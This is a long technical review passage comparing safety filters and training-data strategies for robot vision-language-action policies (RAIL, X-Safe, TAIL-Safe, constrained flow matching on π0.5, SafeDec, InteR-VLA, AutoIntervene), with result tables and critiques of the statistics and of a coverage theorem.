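
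### When the obstacle stays where it is

Braking works best when the hazard moves away. In the sorting task, the person eventually withdraws their hand and the robot continues. But if the hazard is a box that stays on the planned path, the arm stops in front of it. The camera images and joint angles then hardly change, so the policy is likely to propose the same blocked path again.

In the earlier disc example, a CBF filter lets the robot slide round the disc if the policy steers back weakly enough, but a braking filter always stops the robot where its path meets the disc. Römer and colleagues designed PACS for moving obstacles and leave fixed ones, for which the robot would plan a new path, to future work. Huang and colleagues point out that braking cannot give the robot a way round, so they train the policy on several paths instead.

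The stopped robot can move again if the policy happens to predict a safe route past the box, but it stays stopped if the policy only ever predicts the blocked route. Suppose 2 percent of predictions lead safely past the box. The real-robot policies in the PACS study predicted a new chunk about every 0.2 seconds, so the robot would wait 10 seconds on average if the predictions were independent.

*RAIL*, an earlier filter by Jung, Anthony and colleagues (2024), combines learned policies with reachability analysis for fixed obstacles. It checks the first 8 or 16 actions of a plan and whether the robot could stop safely afterwards. If either check fails, the robot carries out a stopping motion that RAIL stored earlier. Unlike in PACS, this motion can leave the policy's path, and RAIL accepts or rejects the whole series of actions at once.

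In one simulated maze test, the diffusion policy always reached the goal, but only 15 percent of runs did so without a violation. With RAIL, 97 percent of runs reached the goal, all of them without a violation, and the average run was only about a tenth longer. The policy evidently had safe routes available, and RAIL blocked the unsafe ones.

Picking a can out of a cluttered bin was harder. These are averages over five versions of each policy, with 50 episodes per version:

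| Policy | Success, without → with RAIL | Safe success, without → with RAIL | Steps per episode, without → with RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 78 → 68 | 58 → 68 | 723 → 1,385 |
| ACT | 74 → 58 | 62 → 58 | 1,435 → 1,294 |

RAIL raised the diffusion policy's safe success even though total success fell, because many of the unfiltered successes had involved pushing other objects aside. For ACT, another policy that predicts action chunks, both rates fell. The diffusion policy's episodes nearly doubled in length, which Jung and colleagues interpret as a sign that the policy and the filter often worked against each other. In one episode, the policy kept generating unsafe plans until it happened to generate one that RAIL accepted.

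The effect also depended on how many actions the robot executed at once. With 8 actions, RAIL raised the diffusion policy's safe success by an average of 9 points across eight versions, but by only 2 points with 16. For ACT, RAIL raised safe success by 2 points with 8 actions and lowered it by 7 with 16. This is probably because RAIL rejects a whole plan if any action in it is unsafe. If each action had an independent 2 percent chance of being unsafe, RAIL would reject 15 percent of 8-action plans and 28 percent of 16-action plans.

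In *X-Safe*, Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) reran RAIL on the can task with a diffusion policy from the RAIL team. Success fell from 73.3 percent without a filter to 53.2 percent with RAIL, a larger loss than in the original study. Their own filter, X-Safe, reduced success less, to 66.4 percent.

X-Safe shortens unsafe actions but keeps their direction. If it can't verify a safe region around the arm in time, it moves the arm towards the middle of the free space it has found. This happened in only 4 percent of time steps, but replacing this retreat with a stop lowered success from 66 to 44 percent because the arm got stuck near obstacles. This is the most direct evidence of how much stopping reduces success when obstacles don't move.

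Moving away from the obstacle can leave the robot going back and forth without finishing its task. On a real arm, with a cylinder in the policy's usual path, X-Safe prevented every collision, but the robot completed only 11 of 25 runs, compared with 13 without the filter. In the failed runs, the filter repeatedly moved the arm back and the policy drove it forward again, because even with more room the policy had no other route to take.

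RAIL's losses cannot be compared directly with PACS's near-zero loss, because RAIL's tests used objects that stayed in the way, while the hazards in the PACS tests moved. No experiment here ran both filters in the same scene.

### Defining safety by where the policy succeeds

PACS avoids unfamiliar positions by keeping the robot on its path. A filter could also change the path, as long as it leads the robot to states where the policy works. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) describes such a filter. Its safe set contains the states and actions from which the policy is likely to complete the task.

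TAIL-Safe gives each state and action three scores. The first measures whether the camera can see the target object, the second whether the image resembles those in the demonstrations, and the third whether the gripper is well placed for a grasp. A small network combines them into one number h, with weights that change during the task. Visibility matters most during the approach, for example, while the gripper inevitably blocks the view during the grasp. A second network then learns a function Q that satisfies

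Q(s, a) = min{h(s, a), γ · Q(s′, π(s′))}

Here s′ is the next state, π(s′) is the action the policy would choose there, and γ is 0.99. If Q is negative, the policy is likely to fail later, even if the current state looks fine. The filter for the Skittles task used a similar equation but assumed the safest possible action at every later step, whereas TAIL-Safe assumes that the policy stays in control. TAIL-Safe therefore estimates how well the policy will do from the state it reaches, which the standard CBF program does not.

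To learn Q without breaking anything, the researchers built a visual simulation of the scene from 100 photographs. In it, they moved objects, disturbed the policy's actions and recorded about 500 rollouts per task, about 40 percent of which failed. On the robot, the filter leaves an action alone if Q is positive. Otherwise it changes the action in small steps in the direction that raises Q fastest, until Q is no longer negative or for at most ten steps.

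This works only if following Q's slope leads to safe actions. A comparison network trained only to tell safe steps from unsafe ones recognised unsafe states almost as well as Q, but its slope was nearly flat in 97 percent of them, and following it led to a safe action in only 7 percent of cases. TAIL-Safe therefore trains Q to fall steadily as an action moves away from a successful one. With that slope, recovery succeeded every time, though the test used TAIL-Safe's own Q to judge success.

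The researchers tested a flow-matching policy on picking up a sweet and on moving an object to a bowl, with the objects shifted by up to 5 cm and turned by up to 30 degrees. In 50 runs per condition on a real arm, success rose from 25 to 100 percent on the first task and from 20 to 100 percent on the second. The 25 percent must be approximate, since 25 percent of 50 runs is 12.5, but the improvement is far too large to be due to chance. The filter needed less than one recovery per run on average.

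Changing a policy's direction therefore doesn't have to hurt performance if the change leads towards states where the policy has succeeded. PACS gets a similar benefit without learning where those states are, but it can't help a policy whose planned path is already wrong.

TAIL-Safe's assurance is empirical and holds only for disturbances like those in the simulated rollouts. The simulation also modeled contact too favorably, predicting success for 8 percent of the grasps that failed in reality. The method requires a deterministic policy, so it would need changes for a model like π0.5, which starts each chunk from random noise.

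Most importantly for the comparison with PACS, none of TAIL-Safe's three scores measures the distance to a person or an obstacle. TAIL-Safe protects task success but does not guarantee that the robot avoids collisions. A collision filter could use a function like Q to choose, from several safe corrections, the one from which the policy is most likely to finish the task. Ahmed and Begum did not test that combination.

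## Correcting the motion while the model is still generating it

A filter that checks one command at a time acts late, so its corrections have to be large. Suppose the gripper is heading for an obstacle and has to pass 5 cm to one side of its current line. A 14-degree turn is enough 20 cm before the obstacle, but at 2 cm, where AEGIS would first act on a gripper moving at 0.2 m/s, the gripper has to turn 68 degrees or stop. The policy had already generated the motion that leads to the collision well before that point, since a chunk of ten actions at 20 commands per second covers the next half second, or 10 cm at this speed.

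A flow-matching model builds a chunk over several steps, so a program can inspect the unfinished chunk, change it and let the model continue from the changed version. The idea comes from path planning. *SafeDiffuser* (2023) put barrier conditions inside a planner that generates whole paths by removing noise, and *Safe Flow Matching* (Dai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did the same for a flow-matching planner. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, July 2026) applied the idea to π0.5.

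### From a noisy chunk to a corrected path

The version of π0.5 in these tests generates ten actions in ten flow-matching steps. After each step, the program adds up the velocities in the unfinished chunk to predict where the gripper would go:

p_j = p₀ + Δt · (a₁ + … + a_j), for j = 1, …, 10

Here p₀ is the gripper's current position and Δt the time between commands. The program treats the gripper as an ellipsoid and the obstacle as a sphere. B_j is the estimated gap between them at position p_j, minus a safety margin of 1 cm. The barrier condition has to hold between every pair of neighbouring positions:

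B_j ≥ (1 − γ) · B_{j−1}

Setting γ = 0.9 is a loose limit because it lets B shrink by up to 90 percent from one position to the next. For a gripper moving head-on at 0.2 m/s, a program that checked only the next action would first act at a gap of about 2.1 cm, much like AEGIS. Checking all ten actions increases that gap to about 11 cm, so the early response comes from looking ahead rather than from a stricter rule.

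If the condition fails anywhere, a solver looks for the smallest correction δ to the ten velocities that restores it:

minimise ‖δ‖² subject to B_j ≥ (1 − γ) · B_{j−1} for all ten positions

Each action shifts every later position, so the solver can spread a correction over several early actions. The optimal way to move the tenth position 5 cm sideways is to add 0.5 cm to each of the first ten actions, which requires a sideways speed of 10 cm/s. Making the same shift in a single action would require 1 m/s.

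The program adds δ to the chunk and passes the result to the model for the next flow-matching step. According to English and colleagues, the later steps adapt the motion to the correction, so the finished chunk is both safe and consistent with what the model has learned. If a filter acts after generation, the model has no steps left in which to adapt.

### Results on SafeLIBERO

These are the published results for 400 episodes per suite, in percent. Each cell gives π0.5 without a filter, then AEGIS, then constrained flow matching:

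| Suite | No collision | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 15.3 / 75.5 / 76.5 | 59.8 / 73.3 / 76.8 |
| Goal | 23.8 / 81.5 / 88.3 | 54.3 / 75.3 / 87.3 |
| Object | 23.0 / 74.8 / 84.0 | 53.8 / 80.3 / 85.8 |
| Long | 12.8 / 79.6 / 82.5 | 35.8 / 43.8 / 76.8 |
| All | 18.7 / 77.9 / 82.8 | 50.9 / 68.1 / 81.6 |

The abstract reports improvements over AEGIS of 6.3 percent in collision avoidance and 19.8 percent in success. These are relative gains, equal to 5.0 and 13.5 percentage points.

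About 60 percent of the gain in success comes from the Long suite, where constrained flow matching did better than AEGIS in all eight scenarios. The paper does not report the safe success rate for this suite, but it must have risen too, because at least 59 percent of episodes succeeded without a collision under constrained flow matching, and at most 44 percent could have under AEGIS. English and colleagues attribute the gap to the repeated encounters with obstacles in these tasks, since each correction after generation pushes the policy further from its training data and the effects add up.

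The collision results are less consistent. AEGIS avoided collisions more often than constrained flow matching in 14 of the benchmark's 32 scenarios. In the soup and tomato sauce task at Level II, AEGIS had mostly replaced collisions with other failures. Constrained flow matching raised success there from 30 to 70 percent but lowered the collision-free share from 98 to 74 percent. In the milk task at Level I, success rose from 74 to 96 percent while the collision-free share fell from 78 to 46 percent, so at least half of the episodes succeeded despite a collision.

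Some of these collisions involve parts of the arm that the method does not model. The distance formula may also contribute, because it tends to overestimate the gap between the gripper and the obstacle. It measures from the point where a line between their centres leaves the gripper's ellipsoid, which is usually not the point closest to the obstacle. If the obstacle's centre is 10 cm away along both the 6 cm and the 12 cm axis of the ellipsoid, the error is about 0.7 cm, which is most of the safety margin.

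### What else differed from AEGIS

Constrained flow matching received the obstacles' exact positions from the simulator. The AEGIS figures come from the first version of Hu and colleagues' paper, where AEGIS had to find the obstacle with its own vision programs. Hu and colleagues blame perception and modelling for AEGIS's remaining collisions, so exact positions alone might account for the 5-point difference in collision avoidance.

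Perception is a weaker explanation for the gap on Long. When Wilkinson and colleagues gave AEGIS the correct obstacle, it still completed only 45 percent of the Long episodes. The locked gripper in the first AEGIS tests does not explain the gap either, because AEGIS did little better on Long once the gripper could rotate. But the unfiltered policy gained 18.5 points from rotation. If the gripper could rotate in the new tests, the gain over an unfiltered robot is therefore closer to 22 points than to 41.

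Constrained flow matching also had more time than AEGIS. Hu and colleagues stopped AEGIS episodes after 300 steps, or 550 in the Long suite. In 7 of the 32 scenarios, the average episode under constrained flow matching exceeded that limit, reaching 484 steps in one Object task. Some of its successes may therefore have come after an AEGIS episode would have ended, but the published averages do not show how many.

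The new method differs from AEGIS both in looking ten actions ahead and in correcting the motion during generation. English and colleagues did not test applying the same ten-step correction once, to the finished chunk. If that worked equally well, the gain would come from looking ahead, and letting the model adapt during generation would matter little.

### When a model can absorb a correction

An invented example shows what it takes for the model to absorb a correction. Suppose half the demonstrations go straight across a table and half pass 10 cm to the left. An obstacle then blocks every path less than 6 cm to the left of the straight one. Let x be the leftward offset of the unfinished path, and let τ run from 0 to 1 during generation. For an ideal flow-matching model, the finished path goes left if x is above 5τ cm and straight if it is below.

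Halfway through generation, the dividing line is at 2.5 cm. If x is 0 at that point, the smallest safe correction moves it to 6 cm, well past the line. The remaining steps then move it to 10 cm, on a route that demonstrators took. A filter acting on the finished chunk would have left the path at 6 cm, where no demonstrator went. In this example, correcting during generation works as English and colleagues describe.

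Now suppose that all the demonstrations went straight. The ideal model moves x back towards 0 whatever the program does. Without further corrections, a change made after the fifth of ten steps would shrink to a fifth of its size by the ninth step and vanish at the tenth. The program corrects the chunk once more after the tenth step, when the model has no steps left to adapt, and the path ends at 6 cm, just as it does with a filter applied after generation. Correcting early can therefore select a safe route only if the policy has already learned one.

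A chunk consistent with the model can also start from an unfamiliar state, where the model's output may be poor with or without corrections. English and colleagues did not measure how far the visited states were from the demonstrations, so their explanation for the Long results remains a hypothesis. Two of their observations suggest that unfamiliar states still occur. In one Spatial task, the obstacle forced the arm's joints to bend far beyond their usual range, and success at Level II was 70 percent, compared with 88 percent for AEGIS. They also attribute the long episodes mainly to the policy producing neutral actions when its sensory input was uninformative.

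### Evidence from path planning

*SafeFlowMatcher* (Yang, Jang and Han, 2025) measured how much corrections during generation change the result, using planners that generated paths through a maze with two forbidden regions. SafeDiffuser and SafeFM, its flow-matching counterpart, corrected the path at every generation step, starting from pure noise. The SafeFlowMatcher planner first generated a rough path in one uncorrected step, then refined it with corrections on.

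For each planner, the researchers generated 100 paths with corrections and 100 without. They compared the two sets by their energy distance, which is zero if both have the same distribution and grows as they diverge. They also counted local traps, where part of a path sticks at the edge of a forbidden region and leaves a large jump between neighbouring points. The ranges cover three variants of the barrier condition:

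| Planner | Corrections begin | Energy distance | Paths with a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDiffuser | at pure noise | 0.229 | 69–100% |
| SafeFM | at pure noise | 0.097 | 12–100% |
| SafeFlowMatcher | after a rough path | 0.061 | 0% |

SafeDiffuser and SafeFM also changed parts of the path that were already safe. Yang and colleagues attribute this to feeding the corrected path back into the network, which can make the deviation grow and spread in the following steps. Constrained flow matching relies on the same feedback to improve the chunk. Whether feedback helps or harms seems to depend on when the corrections begin, since SafeFlowMatcher also feeds corrected paths back, but only once they have a recognisable shape.

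Huang, Lederer and colleagues (2025), in *SAD-Flower*, reached a similar conclusion. Their planner leaves the first part of generation alone and then enforces

dh/dt ≥ −φ(t) · h, with φ(t) = c/(1 − t)²

This resembles the usual barrier condition, except that t measures the progress of generation from 0 to 1 instead of time on the robot. Because φ grows without limit as t approaches 1, an unsafe planned state has to reach the safe set by the end of generation. In the maze tests, the plans met the safety limits for every starting time tried, and a later start could further improve the planner's score.

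English and colleagues start correcting after the first step, when the chunk is still about nine tenths noise and a predicted collision is weak evidence about the finished motion. The planning results suggest that waiting a few steps might work better, though nobody has reported testing this on π0.5. Their method, constrained flow matching, does avoid one cause of local traps because it computes each position from the actions before it. The planners in the table correct each point of a path separately, which can pull neighbouring points apart.

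Neither planning study establishes whether a corrected VLA stays in familiar states. The energy distance compares corrected paths with uncorrected ones, not with demonstrations, so a switch to another demonstrated route would count as a large change. An unusual path is also less of a problem for a planner than for a VLA. Once the planner has generated a whole route to the goal, another controller can follow it, but a VLA has to keep choosing actions from the images it receives along the way.

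### A test on a real arm

*Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching* (2026) reports more than 150 trials of a similar method with π0 on a small SO-101 arm. The method combines the barrier values h₁, …, hₙ for the whole chunk into a single smooth function. The standard form of such a function is

h = −(1/k) · log(e^(−kh₁) + … + e^(−khₙ))

This value never exceeds the smallest hᵢ, so keeping it non-negative keeps every action in the chunk safe. A larger k brings it closer to the smallest hᵢ and makes the method less cautious. These are the results in percent:

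| Method | Safe trials | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| π0 without a filter | 15.0 | 75.0 |
| CBF filter after generation | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| Barrier inside flow matching | 100.0 | 77.4 |

The improvement in safety is too large to be due to chance, but the difference in success could be. With about 50 trials per method, the 95 percent interval for the gain in success over the external filter would run from about −8 to 27 percentage points. The external filter is also a weak baseline because it fails in almost a third of trials, and a better one might have narrowed the gap in safety.

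The project also includes a proof that bounds the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of corrected chunks and the distribution the model is meant to produce. This distance is the least average shift in the chunks needed to turn one distribution into the other. The bound is relevant to the claim about absorption, but it covers the actions in one chunk, not the states the robot reaches over many chunks.

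### Policies that choose one token at a time

Some policies represent actions as tokens instead of using flow matching, and choose the tokens one at a time, as a language model does. *SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2026) enforces safety as the policy chooses each token. The user writes a rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "always stay out of this area". SafeDec predicts where each candidate action would take the robot and scores the result against the rule.

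The hard version of SafeDec excludes candidate actions that would break the rule. If a policy gives "forward" a probability of 90 percent, "left" 6 percent and "right" 4 percent, and going forward is forbidden, the probability of "left" rises to 60 percent and that of "right" to 40 percent. The robot always takes an action to which the policy gave some probability, but that probability may have been low, so this method too can lead to unfamiliar states. The guarantee that the robot will follow the rule also depends on the assumed model of its motion. The softer version keeps all the candidates and shifts probability towards those with better scores, and a weight β sets the size of the shift.

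The SafeDec experiments covered three navigation policies, so the results do not show how it would affect a robot arm. An accompanying post, *Constrained Decoding for Robot Foundation Models*, describes the effect of β on two of them. For PoliFormer, rule compliance and task success both rose until β reached 10, after which compliance kept improving but success fell. For Flare, larger values of β improved compliance but reduced success.

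## InteR-VLA: demonstrations that cover where the filter sends the robot

InteR-VLA aims to teach a policy safe alternative routes before deployment. Huang and colleagues, from the Technical University of Munich, the University of Utah and Hon Hai Research Institute, published it in November 2026. They change the training data and leave the filter as it is. People demonstrate each task in several ways, so that when the filter pushes the arm off its usual path, the policy is more likely to know how to continue.

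### Three sets of demonstrations

The team tested a Franka arm on two tabletop tasks, putting a sponge into a basket and closing the drawer of a teacup cabinet. In every test, a stationary obstacle stood on the direct path to the goal, so a filter that only brakes would have left the arm stopped in front of it. The team's filter followed the design of AEGIS.

For each task, the researchers recorded 50 normal demonstrations and used them in every condition. They then added 150 demonstrations of one of three kinds:

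- **Normal:** the demonstrator goes straight to the goal. An obstacle is in the scene but not in the way.
- **Varied paths** ("Diverse" in the paper): the demonstrator takes a curved path or one shifted to the left or right, with no obstacle present.
- **Avoidance routes** ("Multi"): an obstacle blocks the direct path, and the demonstrator passes above it, to its left or to its right.

Every policy therefore learned from 200 demonstrations, and any difference between the policies comes from what the demonstrations contained. The varied paths are easier to collect because nobody has to know in advance what the robot will need to avoid. The avoidance routes resemble the main tests more closely, because the obstacles in those tests had the same types, sizes and positions as in the avoidance demonstrations.

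The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 and GR00T N1.5 on each dataset and ran 20 rollouts per condition. These are the shares of rollouts in which the robot completed the task, in percent:

| Task and model | Normal data, no filter | Normal data, filter | Varied paths, filter | Avoidance routes, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 30 | 5 | 65 | 75 |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 35 | 40 | 75 | 75 |
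| Drawer, π0.5 | 45 | 5 | 75 | 90 |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 70 | 40 | 70 | 90 |

Without a filter, the robot collided in every rollout, so the safe success rate in the first column is zero throughout. With the filter, it never collided, so the success rate and the safe success rate are the same in the other columns.

There were no collisions in these tests, whereas AEGIS let through collisions in almost a third of its simulated episodes. However, the scenes here were simpler, each with one obstacle to find, in plain view on the path.

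### What the filter changed and what the data changed

With normal data, the filter cut π0.5's success from 30 to 5 percent on the sponge task and from 45 to 5 percent on the drawer task. GR00T completed 8 of 20 sponge rollouts with the filter and 7 without it, so the filter removed every collision without visibly reducing success. On the drawer task, GR00T's success fell from 70 to 40 percent. The study does not explain why the same filter in the same scene hurt π0.5 so much more than GR00T.

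In the sponge task, the progress scores suggest that π0.5 usually failed before reaching the sponge. If the task's four milestones count equally, the published mean and standard deviation fit one success, six rollouts that reached the sponge without grasping it, and 13 that never reached it. Such early failures are consistent with a policy that failed because the robot was in an unfamiliar position, but also with an arm that stalled in front of the obstacle.

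Both new datasets restored most of the lost success, and in three of the four rows the filtered robot completed the task more often than the unfiltered one had. The exception is GR00T on the drawer task with varied paths, where success returned to exactly 70 percent, this time without collisions.

InteR-VLA reports in its abstract that safe success rises from 0 to as much as 90 percent. This comparison changes both the training data and the filter, since the 0 percent policy was trained on normal data and ran without a filter, while the 90 percent policy was trained on data with avoidance routes and ran with one. On the drawer task, adding the filter alone raised π0.5 from 0 to 5 percent and GR00T from 0 to 40 percent. Adding the new data then raised both to 90 percent, a further gain of 85 points for π0.5 and 50 for GR00T.

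For π0.5, the effect of the data is too large to be chance. The difference between 1 and 13 successes in 20 rollouts has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 31 to 77 percentage points. The evidence for GR00T is weaker. With varied paths, its success on the drawer rose from 8 to 14 rollouts out of 20, but the interval for that gain is about −1 to 54 points, which includes zero. These intervals account only for chance variation between rollouts. A second training run on the same data could produce a somewhat different policy, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

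The tests also don't show which of the new datasets is better. Over both tasks and both models, the filtered robot succeeded in 57 of 80 rollouts after training on varied paths and 66 of 80 after training on avoidance routes, a difference of 11 percentage points with an interval of about −2 to 24. This is encouraging for a developer who doesn't know which obstacles the robot will meet, since the varied-path demonstrations needed none.

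### Better recovery or fewer corrections

Huang and colleagues explain the gain by recovery: the filter still pushes the arm aside, but the policy now knows the states it reaches. One of their own tests points to another contribution. They ran the retrained π0.5 policies on the sponge task with the filter switched off and counted the rollouts without a collision, in percent:

| Obstacles | Varied paths, no filter | Avoidance routes, no filter | Either dataset, filter |
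|---|---|---|---|
| As in the main tests | 80 | 65 | 100 |
| Unfamiliar | 50 | 35 | 100 |

As the researchers conclude, these figures show that the data cannot replace the filter, because a robot that hits an unfamiliar obstacle in half its runs is not safe. But with normal data the unfiltered policy hit the obstacle every time, so the new data also taught the policy to miss it in most runs. This is more surprising for the varied paths than for the avoidance routes, because the demonstrators of the varied paths had nothing to avoid. A policy that has learned to curve left and right may pass beside an obstacle in the middle.

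If the policy proposes a path that misses the obstacle, the filter has little to correct. With varied demonstration paths, the robot avoided the obstacle in 80 percent of rollouts without the filter and succeeded in 65 percent with it. Because 65 is less than 80, all of the filtered robot's successes could have come in rollouts where the filter barely acted. In that case, the data would have reduced the number of corrections without making the policy better at coping with them.

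The results with unfamiliar obstacles make this extreme reading unlikely. The unfiltered policies often collided in those tests, yet the filtered ones still succeeded in at least 55 percent of rollouts in some of the hardest scenes. Some of those successes probably followed a substantial correction, but the number is unknown because the paper reports no intervention rates.

The varied data could also weaken the pull to the centre that causes the stall in the disc example, because a policy trained on demonstrations that pass on the left is less likely to steer back to the centre from there. Better knowledge of unfamiliar states, fewer collisions in the proposed paths and a weaker pull to the centre would all raise the success rate, and the experiment measured only their combined effect.

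### Other obstacles, smaller datasets and a second task

The researchers next made the obstacles twice as wide, 30 percent taller or both. They also tried new types of obstacle and new positions outside the area used in the demonstrations. In all of these settings, both new datasets beat normal data by at least 20 percentage points with the filter on. The best result was again 90 percent, for GR00T with avoidance routes and enlarged obstacles. With obstacles in new positions, GR00T put the sponge in the basket in 70 percent of rollouts after training on varied paths and 65 percent after training on avoidance routes, a difference of one rollout.

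The experiments also included two harder scenes, one with two obstacles blocking the way to the sponge and one with a gooseneck-shaped object in front of the drawer. When trained on normal data, the filtered π0.5 succeeded in 0 percent of rollouts in the first scene and 5 percent in the second. When trained on either new dataset, it succeeded in at least 55 percent in both scenes, so the policies had not merely memorised a way round one particular object.

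Variety mattered more than quantity, since 100 demonstrations, half of them varied, were far more useful than 200 that all took the direct path. With 50 additional demonstrations instead of 150, the filtered π0.5 still succeeded on the sponge task in 50 percent of rollouts when the added data had varied paths and in 60 percent when it had avoidance routes. With normal data, it stayed at 5 percent.

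Another test varied the number of avoidance routes in a dataset of fixed size. Success rose with two routes and again with three, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the variety of behaviour causes the gain. But the step from one route to two does not fully isolate variety, because it also changed which routes the policy knew. The single route went above the obstacle, while the pair went left and right. If the filter in this scene tends to push the gripper sideways, two sideways routes would help more than one overhead route for that reason alone.

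The most surprising result is that avoidance demonstrations for one task improved performance on another task that had none. InteR-VLA trained π0.5 on 100 avoidance demonstrations for the sponge and 100 normal demonstrations for the drawer, then tested it on the drawer with the filter on. This policy closed the drawer in 65 percent of rollouts, compared with 5 percent for a policy trained only on normal demonstrations. If the effect holds more widely, developers could collect avoidance demonstrations for a few tasks and rely on them for others. So far the evidence comes from one pair of tasks, one model and 20 rollouts.

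### The coverage proposition

The paper supports its method with a short theorem. It measures the distance between two distributions of states, q and r, by

TV(q, r) = ∫ |q(s) − r(s)| ds

This is zero if the distributions are identical and 2 if they share no states. As before, p₀ is the distribution of states in the normal demonstrations and pₛ the distribution that the robot visits with the filter running. Let p_ν be the distribution in the newly collected demonstrations and β their share of the dataset, which is 150/200 = 0.75 in the main experiments. The combined dataset then has the distribution

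p_mix = (1 − β)p₀ + βp_ν

Proposition 1 states that if the new demonstrations are closer to filtered deployment than the normal ones, so that TV(p_ν, pₛ) < TV(p₀, pₛ), then the combined dataset is closer too:

TV(p_mix, pₛ) < TV(p₀, pₛ)

The proof takes two steps. Since the weights 1 − β and β add up to 1,

p_mix − pₛ = (1 − β)(p₀ − pₛ) + β(p_ν − pₛ)

Taking absolute values, integrating and applying the triangle inequality gives

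TV(p_mix, pₛ) ≤ (1 − β)TV(p₀, pₛ) + βTV(p_ν, pₛ)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of TV(p₀, pₛ) and a distance that is smaller by assumption, so it is below TV(p₀, pₛ) for any β above zero.

The theorem is correct, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumption. Suppose the filtered robot spends 40 percent of its time on the direct path and 60 percent beside it, while in the normal demonstrations the robot never leaves the direct path. The distance between these two distributions is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. If the robot spends half its time in each place in the varied demonstrations, their distance from the filtered distribution is only 0.2. When varied demonstrations make up three quarters of the combined dataset (β = 0.75), the robot is on the direct path 62.5 percent of the time in that dataset, and the distance is 0.45.

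Suppose instead that the filter pushes the gripper upwards, so that the robot spends 60 percent of its time above the direct path. The same varied demonstrations are now 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.2 away, no closer than the normal ones. The combined dataset is also 1.2 away, so the extra variety doesn't reduce the distance. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends on where the filter sends the arm. Huang and colleagues did not measure this, but chose path variations that a collision filter seemed likely to cause.

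Another difficulty is that the assumption fails if the paper's definition of a state is taken literally. A state consists of the instruction and everything the robot observes, including the camera images. In deployment, the fixed camera always shows an obstacle on the direct path, and neither the normal demonstrations nor the varied paths contain such an image. Neither distribution therefore shares any states with pₛ, so both distances are 2. The assumption is plausible only for a coarser description of the state, such as the gripper's position, and only if the network handles similar images in similar ways.

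For the same reason, the theorem does not cover the transfer result. A demonstration with the sponge instruction shares no state with a rollout that has the drawer instruction, so it cannot bring the dataset closer to filtered deployment on the drawer. Yet those demonstrations seem to have raised success from 5 to 65 percent, which suggests that what π0.5 learned from them generalised well beyond the states it had seen.

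The proposition also treats pₛ as fixed, so it compares the new dataset with deployment under the old policy, even though the robot will run the new policy.

Closer coverage does not guarantee success. If each wrong command counts as an error of 1 and each right one as 0, the policy's average error over pₛ can exceed its average error over the training data by at most half the distance between the two distributions. In the sideways-push example, this limit falls from 0.6 to 0.225. A 20-second task at 15 commands per second has 300 commands, so the limit still allows about 67 extra wrong ones, and a single one may be enough to drop the sponge.

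Theory also gives reason to doubt that coverage in this sense is the right measure. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) point out that an expert's own demonstrations already score as high as possible on standard measures of coverage, yet errors can still grow exponentially with task length. They prove that adding random noise to the expert's movements during data collection can prevent this growth if the expert's behaviour damps small disturbances. The noise pushes the robot slightly off its path in the directions where errors grow, so the data include the expert's response to them.

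The theorem of Zhang and colleagues concerns small deviations around one path. A filter can hold an arm several centimetres away from that path for seconds, and small noise around a straight path would not show a policy how to pass an obstacle 10 cm wide. Demonstrations with varied routes and demonstrations with noise might complement each other, since the routes would cover large detours and the noise would cover small errors along each route. InteR-VLA did not include noisy demonstrations, so this is a guess.

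### What variety costs when nothing is in the way

More varied demonstrations are not always better. If half the demonstrators go left and half go right from the same starting image, the policy has no cue for choosing between them. It may switch routes halfway, or steer down the middle when either route alone would have worked.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Entropy*, measured this cost without a filter or an obstacle. They moved all the demonstrated paths to a common target, scaled them to the same length and computed

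H = ln d + ln(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

Each λ is the variance of the paths along one independent direction of change in shape, and d is the effective number of such directions. H therefore rises when the paths differ in more ways or by larger amounts.

For diffusion policies trained from scratch in simulation, success first rose with H and then fell. More data or an easier task moved the peak towards less variety. For a fine-tuned π0.5 that stacked cubes, success fell more or less steadily as variety grew, without first rising. In tests on a real arm with the smaller policy ACT, success rose and then fell for stacking cubes, but declined steadily for placing a toy and opening a drawer. Luo and colleagues suggest that a learner that already does a task well has little to gain from extra variety and is more easily confused by it.

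InteR-VLA used the same model and found a large benefit from varied demonstrations, but its filtered robot had to leave its preferred path in every test. The robot in the stacking test could always take its preferred path, so the variety lowered its performance without ever being needed. Whether variety is worthwhile therefore depends on how often something blocks the way. Huang and colleagues do not report how their retrained policies perform in scenes without a blocking obstacle, so it is unknown how much the variety hurts performance there. They did keep 50 normal demonstrations in each dataset, which may limit the harm.

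The kind of variety in the demonstrations matters too. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) reports that differences in speed between demonstrators interfere with policy learning, and that removing them improves performance substantially. A team that follows the InteR-VLA approach should probably vary the route but keep the speed consistent.

### Corrections from deployment

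A team can collect corrections during deployment, with an approach similar to DAgger, instead of guessing where the filter will send the arm. A person takes over when the robot gets into trouble, so if the filter is running, each correction starts from a state the filtered robot reached.

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, August 2026) automates the decision to take over. It stores the images and actions from all the training demonstrations. While the robot works, a monitor finds the stored moments that look most like the current camera images and compares the actions recorded there with the chunk that the policy proposes. The monitor hands control to the operator if the images match too poorly or the actions differ too much at two checks in a row. The policy keeps making predictions in the background and gets control back once they match the stored data again.

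The monitor sets its limits using six demonstrations held out of training. For example, while the policy is in control, the monitor rejects an image match worse than 95 percent of those in the held-out demonstrations. After each round, the team adds the operator's segments from successful rollouts to the dataset and retrains the policy.

Tang and Zhi tested this with ACT on seven real two-armed tasks, such as folding a towel or packing a box with a lid. These are averages over the seven tasks, with 25 rollouts per task and method:

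| Training data | Success (%) | Extra operator control per task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 demonstrations | 30.9 | none |
| 10 more full demonstrations | 56.0 | 466 s |
| Two rounds of takeovers, timed by the operator | 68.6 | 180 s |
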